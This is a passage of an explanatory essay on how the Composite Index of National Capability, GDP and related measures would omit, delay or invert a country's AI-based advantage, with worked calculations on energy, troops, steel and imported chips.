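# Why Standard National-Capability Indices Would Misread an AI-Based Advantage

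## National power and AI-based advantage

National power is a state's ability to get its way with other states, even when they resist. Governments estimate it when they decide how large an army to keep, which allies to court and which disputes to let go. Scholars estimate it to explain why major wars start and who wins them. Both often use a composite index, which combines several indicators into a single score by a fixed rule. A standard example is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's share of the world total across six components, including population and steel output.

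Political scientists designed the standard national-capability indices for a world of factories and mass armies. In late 2026, the leading AI systems prove famous theorems, find flaws in encryption and speed up the research that produces their successors. A country well ahead in such systems may have an advantage in a dispute with a rival, but an index based on population, steel, energy and soldiers might not show it.

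### Resources and outcomes

To judge how powerful a state is, one can look at what it has or at what it wins.

Nicholas Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from the sociologist Max Weber's notion of power as the "opportunity to have one's will prevail" in a relationship with someone who may resist. Measuring power by counting victories commits what Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy, which confuses power with its successful use. The standard example is the Vietnam War. North Vietnam achieved its goals and the United States did not, so a measure based on outcomes would rank the United States of the 1960s as the weaker state, and few people would agree. Outcomes also depend on factors other than strength, above all commitment. A stronger state that cares less may win the first round and then lose interest,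 while the weaker one keeps coming back to the issue.

Timing is a further problem. An outcome exists only once the contest is over, and a government wants its estimate before it enters one.

Most scholars measure national power by counting resources. Figures for population, land area, steel output and numbers of soldiers are available in advance, for many countries and over many decades, and anyone can check the arithmetic. This approach assumes that resources turn into results at a fairly steady rate and that resources are facts one can measure. Kitchen doubts both assumptions. To challenge the first, Kitchen cites what the literature calls the vehicle fallacy, which confuses power with the things that produce it. A bottle of whiskey can make someone drunk, but only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker and the company.

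Resource counts have badly misjudged national power before. In the late 1990s the US Army's intelligence staff asked the research institute RAND for something better than the aggregate measures then in use, partly because it feared the United States would miss shifts in power already under way. In the resulting report, *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) noted that most aggregate indicators had rated the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers. But the Soviet Union collapsed from within, and Iraq's forces proved useless in war. The indicators did not measure training, doctrine, leadership or the health of the country's institutions.

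Tellis and colleagues also found that indices with different variables and formulas put the same countries at the top, and that a single variable ranked countries about as well as an elaborate formula did. They concluded that if unrelated variables all yield the same order, the order reveals little about what makes a country strong. Big industrial countries have a lot of everything, so counts of steel, energy and people will tend to rank countries similarly. That agreement is no evidence about a source of strength, such as AI, that none of these counts includes.

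### Is a single score a mistake?

Kitchen goes further and argues that no better list of variables would fix the single score. Scholars designed indices like CINC only to find broad patterns in how great powers balance against one another over long periods, and the indices have a mixed record even at that. Kitchen calls it "a category mistake" to read them as measures of a state's general ability to impose its will.

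According to this argument, adding unlike things requires a common unit or at least a rate of exchange. Prices provide this for goods, but there is no equivalent for diplomats, submarines and control over the world's payment systems, and a state cannot readily turn one of these into another. An index could still weight each resource by its usefulness if international politics concerned a single issue, but states quarrel over many things and need different tools for each. Whoever builds the index therefore has to choose what to count and how much weight to give it, without a standard for making those choices, and then checks whether the resulting ranking looks about right. On this view, there is no underlying quantity for the score to measure.

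Governments still need some estimate of relative power, because defence budgets, alliances and ten-year plans all depend on a view of who is stronger and by how much. A government that refuses to form an explicit view will act on a vague one. Kitchen calls some form of assessment crucial and recommends breaking power up by domain, meaning the particular aspect of another state's behaviour that one wants to affect. For each domain, analysts should ask how what they are measuring produces an effect, and whether rank, the size of the gap or the distance from the leader matters. They should then test their conclusions in war games. Kitchen is less concerned about combining measures within economic and technological domains, where components often have a monetary value.

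Demand for single scores persists and now extends to AI. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, now offers governments a composite measure of national AI capabilities. Kitchen worries that officials who use such tools start to manage the score, much as the owner of a step counter starts thinking about steps instead of health.

Kitchen seems right that no universal quantity of power exists, but the question about AI still matters because officials and scholars continue to read these indices and can come away with a wrong picture of a rival, whether or not the total means anything. Analysts can also examine each component of an index and ask whether a lead in AI would change it, without assuming that the total measures power. This follows Kitchen's own advice, which is to ask first of any metric what connects the number to the resource, and the resource to an effect on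 somebody else.

### Where an AI-based advantage comes from

An AI-based advantage is the extra ability to get its way that a state gains from better AI systems, more running copies of them, or wider use of them. The systems have to be used in ways that increase what the state can bring about, so a country does not have the advantage merely because a company on its soil has trained a very good model.

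Better systems are the most discussed source of an AI-based advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the developer of the Claude models, names four fronts in the competition between the United States and China: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience. It puts intelligence first. Its main example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together unaided. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic sells such models and lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the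 value of a lead. The bug count is still a striking example of what a better model can do. The paper puts the American lead in model quality at "at least several months" but describes such estimates as uncertain.

Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, limits how many copies of a trained model can run at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that this would not decide much. It compares running copies to "virtual employees" and says that with about ten times China's compute, the United States could put about ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself. That ratio is rough, since the same commentary puts the American share of capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, which is closer to six to one. *The Compute Coalition*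 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives a similar American share, around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, with less than 5 percent in the European Union. Either ratio compares how many copies each country could run. How many do useful work also depends on how much compute each copy needs and whether there is work for it to do.

That last condition is the third source, adoption, meaning the spread of AI into the routine work of firms, government and armed forces. China may be better placed here. Although Anthropic emphasizes intelligence, it concedes that China could make up for weaker models if it built nearly-as-good ones into its economy and security services faster and spread cheap versions abroad. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, say Chinese AI firms already prioritize adoption at home and overseas. Many of those firms let anyone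 download and adapt their models for free, while most top American models are closed and cost money to use.

A country can thus lead in one of these respects and trail in another. An analyst who tracks only benchmark scores, or only chips, can misjudge which country is ahead overall even before using an index of national power.

### What leading systems do in late 2026

Three events from November and December 2026 give an idea of the level these systems have reached.

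On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Still, both are moving their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027 instead of over several years as planned, which suggests some urgency. The companies told the US government first, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

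Two weeks earlier, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

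The third event concerns the pace of AI research. METR, an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the gain probably coming from AI doing part of the research. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added from tests of public models that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

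These events bear on state power to very different degrees. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives a state no direct advantage over its rivals, but it matters as a sign of what else the same systems could do. The cryptographic findings are more directly useful, since a government that can read its rivals' messages has an edge in almost any negotiation. Faster research affects how large a lead becomes. If a developer's progress doubles in speed while a rival stays six months behind, the six-month gap represents as much progress as a full year did before.

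### How an index can misread it

One way to test a national-capability index is to see whether a state's score changes when its AI-based advantage grows and everything else about it stays the same. An unchanged score does not by itself show that the index is wrong, because the supposed advantage may have had no practical effect. If the advantage is real, however, the index can err in three ways.

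A standard national-capability index can miss an AI-based advantage, and the clearest example is AI's discovery of cryptographic weaknesses. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries of the United States are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a state with such a store of intercepted messages acquired a working method to break them, it would have no more people, steel, energy or soldiers than the day before, so an index made up of those things would give it the same score.

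An index can also record the advantage late. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians rebased the country's GDP, updating the picture of the economy from which they calculate it, and the figure rose by 89 percent. As Kitchen remarks, no serious scholar would conclude that the country had become almost twice as powerful, though many formulas for national power would imply it. Anyone who had ranked countries by GDP a year earlier would have placed Nigeria too low, and the revision would then have looked like sudden growth. The same could happen with work that AI systems do if statistical offices are slow to find a way of counting it.

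Finally, the score can move in the wrong direction. Many indices treat energy consumption as a sign of industrial strength. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and the larger cluster would use more energy for the same work. The country with the worse chips would therefore score higher on an energy indicator. The effect is small for now but will grow as data centres do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, with an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, at a little over 200 megawatts, which is a very small share of a large country's energy use.

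A national-capability index can omit an AI-based advantage, record it late, or move in the wrong direction, and these errors are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. The score stays flat today whether the index omits the advantage or will record it in five years. Movement in the wrong direction is worse in one respect, because readers may take the change in score as evidence of a real change in capability. Because a composite index adds or averages its components, its total can also hide a mix of these errors, with one component omitting the effects of AI, another recording them late, and a third moving in the wrong direction.

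## The Composite Index of National Capability

Most statistical studies of war use CINC to measure power. Researchers at the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to collect data on states and their wars, assembled the first figures in the 1960s. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online teaching text on conflict research, reports that a Google Scholar search for "CINC score" returns about 1,200 results for 2000 to 2025, and that it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use the measure. The formula is short and public, so anyone can work out how a given change in a country would affect that country's score.

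### How the score works

The index has two demographic components, two industrial ones and two military ones.

| Component | What the project counts |
|---|---|
| Total population | Everyone in the country |
| Urban population | People in cities of at least 100,000 (to 2001) or 300,000 (from 2002) |
| Iron and steel | Tons produced |
| Energy | Primary energy consumed, in tons of coal equivalent |
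| Military personnel | Active troops on 1 January |
| Military expenditure | Current US dollars (British pounds before 1914) |

Primary energy is energy in the form in which a country first obtains it, such as the coal that goes into a power station rather than the smaller amount of electricity that comes out.

The calculation has three steps, which the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for version 5.0 of the data, sets out in full. The researchers first add up each component across all states for a given year. They then divide each state's figure by that total, which turns tons, people and dollars into shares of the world. A state with 300,000 troops in a world with 20 million has a share of 0.015. Finally they average the state's six shares:

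CINC = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + p₆) / 6

Each p is the state's share of the world total for one component. In the codebook's example, a state has shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076. These add up to 0.186, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.031. A score of 0 would mean the state had none of the world's capabilities, and a score of 1 would mean it had all of them. When a figure is missing, the researchers average the others, though about 83 percent of the entries in version 5.0 have all six.

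Because every component is a share of a world total, a state's score can fall when other states grow, even if its own capabilities don't change. The components also have equal weight, so one percent of the world's steel counts as much as one percent of its soldiers or its people. At today's totals, one percent is about 19 million tons of steel, 200,000 active troops or 82 million inhabitants, so one soldier counts as much as 95 tons of steel or roughly 400 inhabitants. These ratios follow from the averaging, not from anyone's choice, and they change whenever a world total does.

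A single component can greatly change a country's score. Version 3.0 of the data contained a typing error that put Russia's military personnel for 2000 at 15.2 million instead of about one million. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, correcting this figure lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05, with no change in its economy, population or weapons.

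### Coverage and scores

The current version, 7.0, covers 1816 to 2022. Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) gives the version's publication date as 25 February 2026, so the newest figures were more than three years old at release. Earlier releases had similar delays, with the 2010 update stopping at 2007 and the 2017 update at 2012. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the index so far covers about one month of the period in which the public has had such chatbots. If AI changed any component in 2026, the change would probably appear in the published scores between 2029 and 2031.

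The 2007 scores listed in Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability* illustrate what the formula favours. China comes first with 0.199 and the United States second with 0.142, followed by India, Japan and Russia. China's score was 40 percent higher than that of the United States, although the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces and had a far larger economy. North Korea ranks 16th, ahead of Canada, and its score is more than three times Israel's. Eritrea, a poor country with a large conscript army, ranks above Norway.

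Bangladesh and Taiwan are perhaps the most revealing comparison for AI. They rank next to each other, at 0.00806 and 0.00801, although Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, including most of those used to train the leading AI systems. The index's steel component does not capture chip production at all, and the other five components capture little of it.

### What its makers claimed for it

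The Correlates of War Project, which built the index, claimed less for it than many of its users do. The project defines power as a nation's ability "to exercise and resist influence" and treats material capabilities as one of several things on which power depends. The index covers only material capabilities.

The Composite Index of National Capability was designed above all to compare states across a very long period. Its indicators therefore had to be meaningful in any given year and mean roughly the same thing from 1816 to the present, for states at very different stages of development. That requirement ruled out many candidates. It would also rule out any direct indicator of AI, since every state's figure would be zero for nearly all of those two centuries. But the requirement has never been applied quite that strictly. The industrial component first measured iron and later switched to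 steel, even though, according to the codebook, the switch itself produced jumps in the series. In principle, steel could be replaced too.

The index also assumes that equal values of an indicator contribute equally to capability, an assumption the project itself describes as "sometimes questionable". A conscript with a rifle counts the same as a technician who directs thirty drones, and a megawatt-hour that heats a badly insulated flat counts the same as one that runs a data centre. The researchers considered weighting countries differently but decided they were not ready to take on the questions this would raise. A critic whose argument appeared on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva objected that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and makes no allowance for the quality of a country's forces.

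The index's makers wanted to capture what scholars broadly agreed were the main components of capability, not to build "the most comprehensive predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis, or war". They left it to later research to find out how far those components account for success.

The index's limited aim provides a possible answer to the criticism that it misses AI. The project also leaves out effective institutions, the competence of citizens and the skill of a country's security elite, on the grounds that these affect how efficiently a state uses its material capabilities but are not themselves material. One could put AI in the same category, since a model that plans better supply routes lets an army move more supplies with the same number of trucks.

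But the distinction is hard to maintain for AI as a whole. Chips, buildings and power lines are as material as a blast furnace, and a government can lose access to them in the same way. And if software takes over much of the work of soldiers and factory workers, it will substitute for the capabilities in the index as well as improve how they are used.

The Correlates of War Project now hosts a separate Arms Technology data set, listed in version 1.1 on its page *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host*. But the CINC formula still has the same six components.

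### How well it predicts who wins

Researchers routinely use CINC to judge which of two states is stronger, often with the capability ratio, which is one state's score divided by the sum of both. Using the 2007 figures, the ratio for the United States against China is 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.199), or about 0.42, so the United States is somewhat weaker by this measure.

If the ratio measured strength well, it should help predict how disputes end. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested this on militarized disputes, meaning confrontations in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses military force. They found the ratio "barely better than random guessing". Part of the reason may be that most such disputes end without a clear winner, which makes them hard to predict from any measure of strength. But Carroll and Kenkel also used machine learning to build an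 alternative, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which they describe as an order of magnitude better.

Carroll and Kenkel built an alternative score from the same data as CINC. They treat its components as separate predictors and combine several statistical models, so that past disputes determine how much each component matters and in what combination. The score estimates how likely country A is to win if it fights country B. When they substituted it for the standard measure in 18 earlier studies that had used power as a control variable, the statistical fit usually improved, including on data not used to fit the models. They also repeated a 2008 study and, unlike the original, found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power.

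Much of CINC's weakness comes from how it combines its components. Steel production, troop numbers and population help predict who will win, but CINC's simple average loses most of that information.

A better formula would not solve the problem of AI. Carroll and Kenkel's method rates two countries with the same six figures as equally strong, whichever has the better AI systems. It also cannot estimate how much those systems add to a country's strength, because it relies on past disputes in which neither side had a large lead in AI. At most, the models could reflect an AI lead indirectly, if the lead changed one of the six components in a regular way.

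The ranking of the two or three most powerful states can depend on which measure of national power is used. *The Balance of Power and War* says that the various measures all correlate strongly, so choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study. That is probably true for studies of the whole world over two centuries, where many pairs of countries differ so much in size that almost any measure will rank them the same way, as with Germany and Luxembourg.

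The same text warns against expecting too much from CINC. Its worked example covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2014. In one analysis, the state with the higher CINC score is more likely to start a confrontation. In the other, unequal pairs are less likely to have a confrontation at all. In both, the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the predicted probability.

### Population, cities and steel

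If a country moves well ahead of its rivals in AI and nothing else about it changes, its population share stays the same. RAND compares running AI copies to "virtual employees," who do not appear in a census. If AI systems in a country of 340 million people did the work of another 100 million, the country's population share would remain at about 4.1 percent. Even if the project's researchers counted these virtual employees as inhabitants, the share would rise only to about 5.3 percent, and the CINC score by 0.002.

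AI might affect births, deaths and migration over several decades, but the direction is hard to predict. Medical advances could lengthen lives, while richer societies have tended to have fewer children.

Urban population is even less likely to reflect an AI-based advantage. Data centres employ few people once they are running, and their builders often look for cheap land and power away from the largest cities. Abilene in Texas, the site of the Stargate data centre, has roughly 130,000 inhabitants. Even if its population doubled, Abilene would fall below the threshold that applies from 2002 onwards, and none of its residents would count towards the urban population of the United States. The change of threshold has probably affected the data more than AI will. The Correlates of War Project warns that it may have altered values significantly between 2001 and 2002.

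A boom in building data centres, power stations and transmission lines raises demand for steel, but the index counts the steel a country produces, not the steel it uses. If American firms build with imported beams, the exporter's score goes up instead of America's. The effect is also small. Suppose each gigawatt of new data-centre capacity took 200,000 tons of steel and the world built 20 gigawatts in a year. That would take four million tons, about 0.2 percent of world output, and would add less than 0.0004 to the score of a country that made all of it.

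Construction for AI would barely reduce the lead that steel already gives China in the index. China makes more than half of the world's steel and the United States about 4 percent. Because the index averages six components, that difference alone puts China about 0.08 ahead, which is more than the whole gap between the two countries' scores in 2007.

### How much energy AI adds

Of the index's components, energy consumption seems most likely to reflect an AI-based advantage, because AI systems use a great deal of energy.

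Nobody publishes a metered total for the world's AI data centres, so this section assumes an average draw of 40 gigawatts over a year. This is about 200 times the draw of the Abilene site as Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe it, and at that site's ratio of power to chips it would supply some 20 million advanced Nvidia processors. Over a year, 40 gigawatts comes to about 350 terawatt-hours of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres, including those that did no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The assumption is therefore reasonable for AI alone in 2026, though it may be high.

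The next step is to convert electricity to primary energy. One terawatt-hour equals 3.6 petajoules, so 350 terawatt-hours contain about 1.26 exajoules. If the electricity came from solar panels, wind turbines or dams, some statisticians would count only that amount as primary energy. If it came from power stations that turn 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, the stations would have burned fuel containing about 3.15 exajoules. The world consumes roughly 600 exajoules of primary energy a year. The index uses tons of coal equivalent instead of joules, but the choice of unit doesn't affect a country's share.

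| | Electricity at face value | Fuel burned at 40% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by AI data centres | 1.26 exajoules | 3.15 exajoules |
| Share of world consumption | 0.0021 | 0.0053 |
| Contribution to CINC (share divided by six) | 0.00035 | 0.00088 |

If one country owned every AI data centre on Earth and had them all on its own soil, they would contribute less than 0.001 to its score. That is at most 2 percent of the gap between China's and the United States' scores in 2007, and less than the gap between Austria's and Cuba's.

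Energy statistics record consumption by territory, so the energy used by a data centre that an American company runs in the Persian Gulf counts towards the host country's score. A country could therefore control far more AI than its energy figures suggest, or host data centres over which it has little say.

AI's energy use is growing quickly. But to add 0.01 to a country's score, about Canada's total in 2007, data centres would need to use more than eleven times as much energy as the calculation assumes, even on the higher of the two estimates. If their use doubled every year while everyone else's stayed flat, they would reach that level around 2030, and with the usual publication delay the change would appear in the index between 2033 and 2035. Even then, the score would be a poor guide to who was ahead, because inefficient chips use more energy and so raise it.

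### Replacing soldiers with machines

A lead in AI could soon change a country's score noticeably through only one of these five components, military personnel, and that change would lower the score.

The Correlates of War Project counts active troops who are under a national government's command, intended for use against foreign enemies and ready for combat on 1 January. It leaves out reserves, frontier guards and most other irregular forces. Drones, autonomous submarines and software agents are not troops, so they are not counted. A country's share of the world's military personnel therefore stays the same if its army adds these systems to its existing troops, and falls if the army replaces troops with them.

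Suppose a country has 1.3 million active troops, about as many as the United States, out of 20 million worldwide. Its share is 0.065, which contributes 0.0108 to its score. It then replaces 300,000 of these troops with machines that do the same job at least as well. It now has one million troops out of 19.7 million, a share of 0.051 that contributes 0.0085, so its score falls by about 0.0024. A rival that keeps two million troops gains slightly because the world total has shrunk.

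Based on the energy calculation, a country that owned all of the world's AI data centres would cancel their whole contribution to its score by cutting about 110,000 soldiers. A state could therefore dominate the AI industry, automate a modest part of its army and end up with a lower score than before.

The score falls only if machines replace soldiers. An army might instead keep its soldiers and give each of them more to do, and armies rarely choose to shrink. Any fall could be smaller if spending on the machines raises military expenditure, or larger if savings on soldiers reduce it.

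Reorganisation has looked like weakness in these data before. The project's source for military personnel listed the Swiss armed forces at 28,000 in 2003, 4,000 from 2005 to 2007, and 23,000 in 2008. The researchers found the lower number in a second source too and linked it to a reform of the Swiss army. Switzerland is unlikely to have lost six-sevenths of its military strength in two years and then regained most of it in one.

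### The American atomic monopoly

The index has left out a major new technology before. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. It was the only country with a weapon that could destroy a city with one aircraft until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

The American CINC score fell from about 0.38 in 1945 to below 0.3 by 1949. This was mainly because the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million, reduced military spending steeply, and lost share in world steel production. American steel output barely changed, but its share of the world total fell from well over half to less than half as European and Soviet steelworks recovered from the war.

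The atomic bomb barely showed up in any of the index's six components. The Manhattan Project, which developed it, cost around $2 billion, less than one percent of US spending on the war. The project used a lot of electricity for a single project, but little compared with the country's total energy consumption. Someone with only the six data series could not tell that the weapon existed, let alone who had it.

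The fall in the American score may have been in the right direction. After demobilisation, the United States could no longer have fought a large land war in Europe at short notice. Its nuclear monopoly was also a smaller advantage than it sounds. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and perhaps 50 in 1948, and the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin for almost a year. Someone who thinks the bomb was nearly useless for diplomacy could consider the falling score about right.

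But the American score would have fallen just as it did even if the bomb had been decisive, and the United States had had a thousand of them in 1946 and a government willing to use them. If the score was an accurate measure of American power in those years, that was a coincidence.

Adding the missing technology as a seventh component would not have been a simple fix. If a state with a six-component score of 0.28 had a monopoly on atomic bombs, its share would be 1 and its new average would be (6 × 0.28 + 1) / 7, or about 0.38. The monopoly would add 0.10 whether the state had one bomb or a thousand. If the leader had 170 bombs, about what the United States had in 1949, and a rival built its first, the rival's share would be 1 in 171. That would contribute less than 0.001 to the rival's score, and the leader would lose equally little. Yet the first Soviet test alarmed American officials and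 helped to persuade President Truman to approve work on the hydrogen bomb. A share of the world total does not measure whether a state has such a weapon at all, or has enough of it, which may be what matters most.

Unlike bombs, AI systems have many uses short of war. That probably makes a lead in AI easier to turn into influence than the atomic monopoly was. It also makes it harder to tell when the lead has ended, because no single test would show everyone that a second country has caught up.

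### The case for steel and energy

There is a serious argument for keeping the old components. CINC is meant to reflect the "breadth and depth" of the resources a nation could bring to a military dispute, and depth matters most when a war lasts longer than anyone planned. At the start of 1941, the United States had a fairly small army for its size but made far more steel than Germany and Japan combined. Within three years it was turning that steel into ships and tanks faster than either could. The war in Ukraine has again made the supply of artillery shells a concern for heads of government. If two states use up their advanced weapons in the first months of a war, the one with more factories, fuel and people has a better chance of replacing them, whatever software it uses to plan the effort.

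AI does not remove these limits, and some of them also constrain its growth. A data centre needs steel, concrete, transformers and, above all, electricity. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If power became the main constraint on AI, China's high energy share would help indicate how fast it could catch up.

The argument about long wars seems sound, and current AI systems have not made industrial depth irrelevant. The argument about data centres is weaker. The energy component measures energy a country already uses, in steelworks, cars and kitchens, but a new data centre needs spare power and a quick grid connection, which even a country with very high consumption may lack. The current distribution of compute also counts against the argument, since the United States has most of the world's AI compute although China is well ahead in both steel and energy.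 Access to advanced chips explains this better than access to electricity does.

The omission therefore matters more in a short contest than in a long one. Steel and energy remain sensible measures for a war of several years between industrial powers. In a dispute that two governments settle within weeks, neither side has time to turn its steel output into weapons, but a state that can already read the other's messages or disable its networks can use that advantage from the first day.

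## GDP and military spending

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year for final use, excluding goods and services that other producers use up along the way. Analysts who find CINC dated often turn to GDP because a rich country can buy soldiers, steel and energy when it needs them. GDP also has no fixed list of products, so it counts a new industry as soon as somebody pays for what it makes. American statisticians publish a first estimate about a month after each quarter ends, while CINC runs years behind.

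A lead in AI should therefore show up in GDP sooner than in CINC, and to some extent it has. But so far economists have mostly found spending on buildings and machines in the American figures, and most of the machines are imported.

### Data centres and imported chips

One way to calculate GDP is to add up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other four terms include foreign goods, which the country did not produce.

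Suppose an American company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $750 million on foreign servers and chips. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $750 million, so GDP rises by only $250 million. Yet the data centre is on American soil and can run as many AI systems as if every part were American. GDP measures production correctly here, but it understates the gain in national power because it subtracts the imported chips that the data centre was built to house.

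The 75 percent comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), a November analysis by a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. American spending on data centres and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without that excess, and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. The estimated effect rises to about 0.6 percent of GDP if it includes extra spending by shareholders who feel richer because AI-related share prices have risen.

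These estimates cover only demand. Furman left out any productivity gain from using AI, and describes the signs of one as "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, a companion page to the analysis, Furman also acknowledges that the model tends to show small responses to any change. Even if the true effect were twice as large, it would be hard to detect in a figure that statisticians routinely revise by several tenths of a percent.

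A year earlier, numbers from the same economist, Furman, had given a very different impression. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his calculation that American growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in information technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) subtracted imports, which Furman's calculation had not, and found that technology investment accounted for about 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting imports reduced its contribution to first-quarter growth from more than one percentage point to about 0.3.

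Subtracting imports can also distort a comparison between rivals. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will reach $139 billion in 2026, about a sixth of Furman's $840 billion figure for the United States. If China made all its own equipment, its full $139 billion would count towards GDP, while the American spending would add only $210 billion directly. A six-to-one American lead in spending would become a lead of 1.5 to one in direct contributions to GDP. China does import chips, so the actual distortion is smaller, but it would grow if export controls pushed China to make more of its own.

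All these figures also depend on guesses about what counts as AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Analysts have to use broad categories such as computers, which include ordinary office machines, or the capital spending of big technology firms. Amazon usually spends the most of these firms, but servers and networking equipment make up only about a third of its property.

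### Sales, free use and work inside firms

Once a data centre is running, its effect on GDP depends on who uses it and whether they pay. Most of the entries below follow Carpinelli and colleagues.

| Use of AI | How it enters GDP |
|---|---|
| A household pays for a chatbot subscription | Consumption |
| A developer rents servers to train a new model | Investment in research |
| A defence ministry runs models on a rented cloud | Government spending |
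| A foreign firm rents servers in the country | Exports |
| A domestic law firm pays for an AI service | A cost of producing legal services, with no separate entry |
| Someone uses a chatbot for free | No entry |

Economists call the law firm's purchase an intermediate input. If the firm sells $100 million of legal advice to households and buys $10 million of AI services to produce it, GDP includes the $100 million once. Adding the AI company's sales would count the same $10 million twice. If the firm used to pay junior lawyers that $10 million, and its clients get the same advice at the same price, GDP does not change. It grows only if the firm sells more advice, or if statisticians judge the advice to be better.

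It is uncertain how much AI production drops out of GDP in this way. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) say in *Measuring the AI Economy* that most of it counts as an intermediate good and nets out. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on the split between intermediate and final use. They assume that a large share goes straight to final users, because few ordinary firms had adopted AI when their paper was written. That assumption is probably out of date, since businesses now use AI much more to write software and handle customers.

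Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. OpenAI had roughly 900 million weekly users when about 5 percent of them paid. A student who learns calculus from the free version adds nothing to the consumption counted in GDP. Neither does someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a computer they already own, however useful the model is and however much goodwill it earns China abroad. Economists know this problem from the early internet. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and fast connections, which GDP reflected poorly.

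Government work matters most for power. Because no one buys the output of an intelligence agency, national accounts value it at the cost of salaries, purchases and wear on equipment. If an agency used AI to translate ten times as many intercepted messages on the same budget, its contribution to GDP would not change. If it did the same extra work with half as many translators, its contribution would fall.

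AI's effects inside firms should eventually appear as higher productivity, meaning more output from the same labor and equipment, but the evidence so far is thin. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect on total productivity still looks small and that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two measures for the year to early 2026. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent, while a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effects of added equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines grew by 0.07 percent.

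Those numbers mostly cover a period before the systems of late 2026. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies lagged investment by years. A country could therefore lead in useful AI for some time before its productivity figures improved.

### When prices fall faster than use grows

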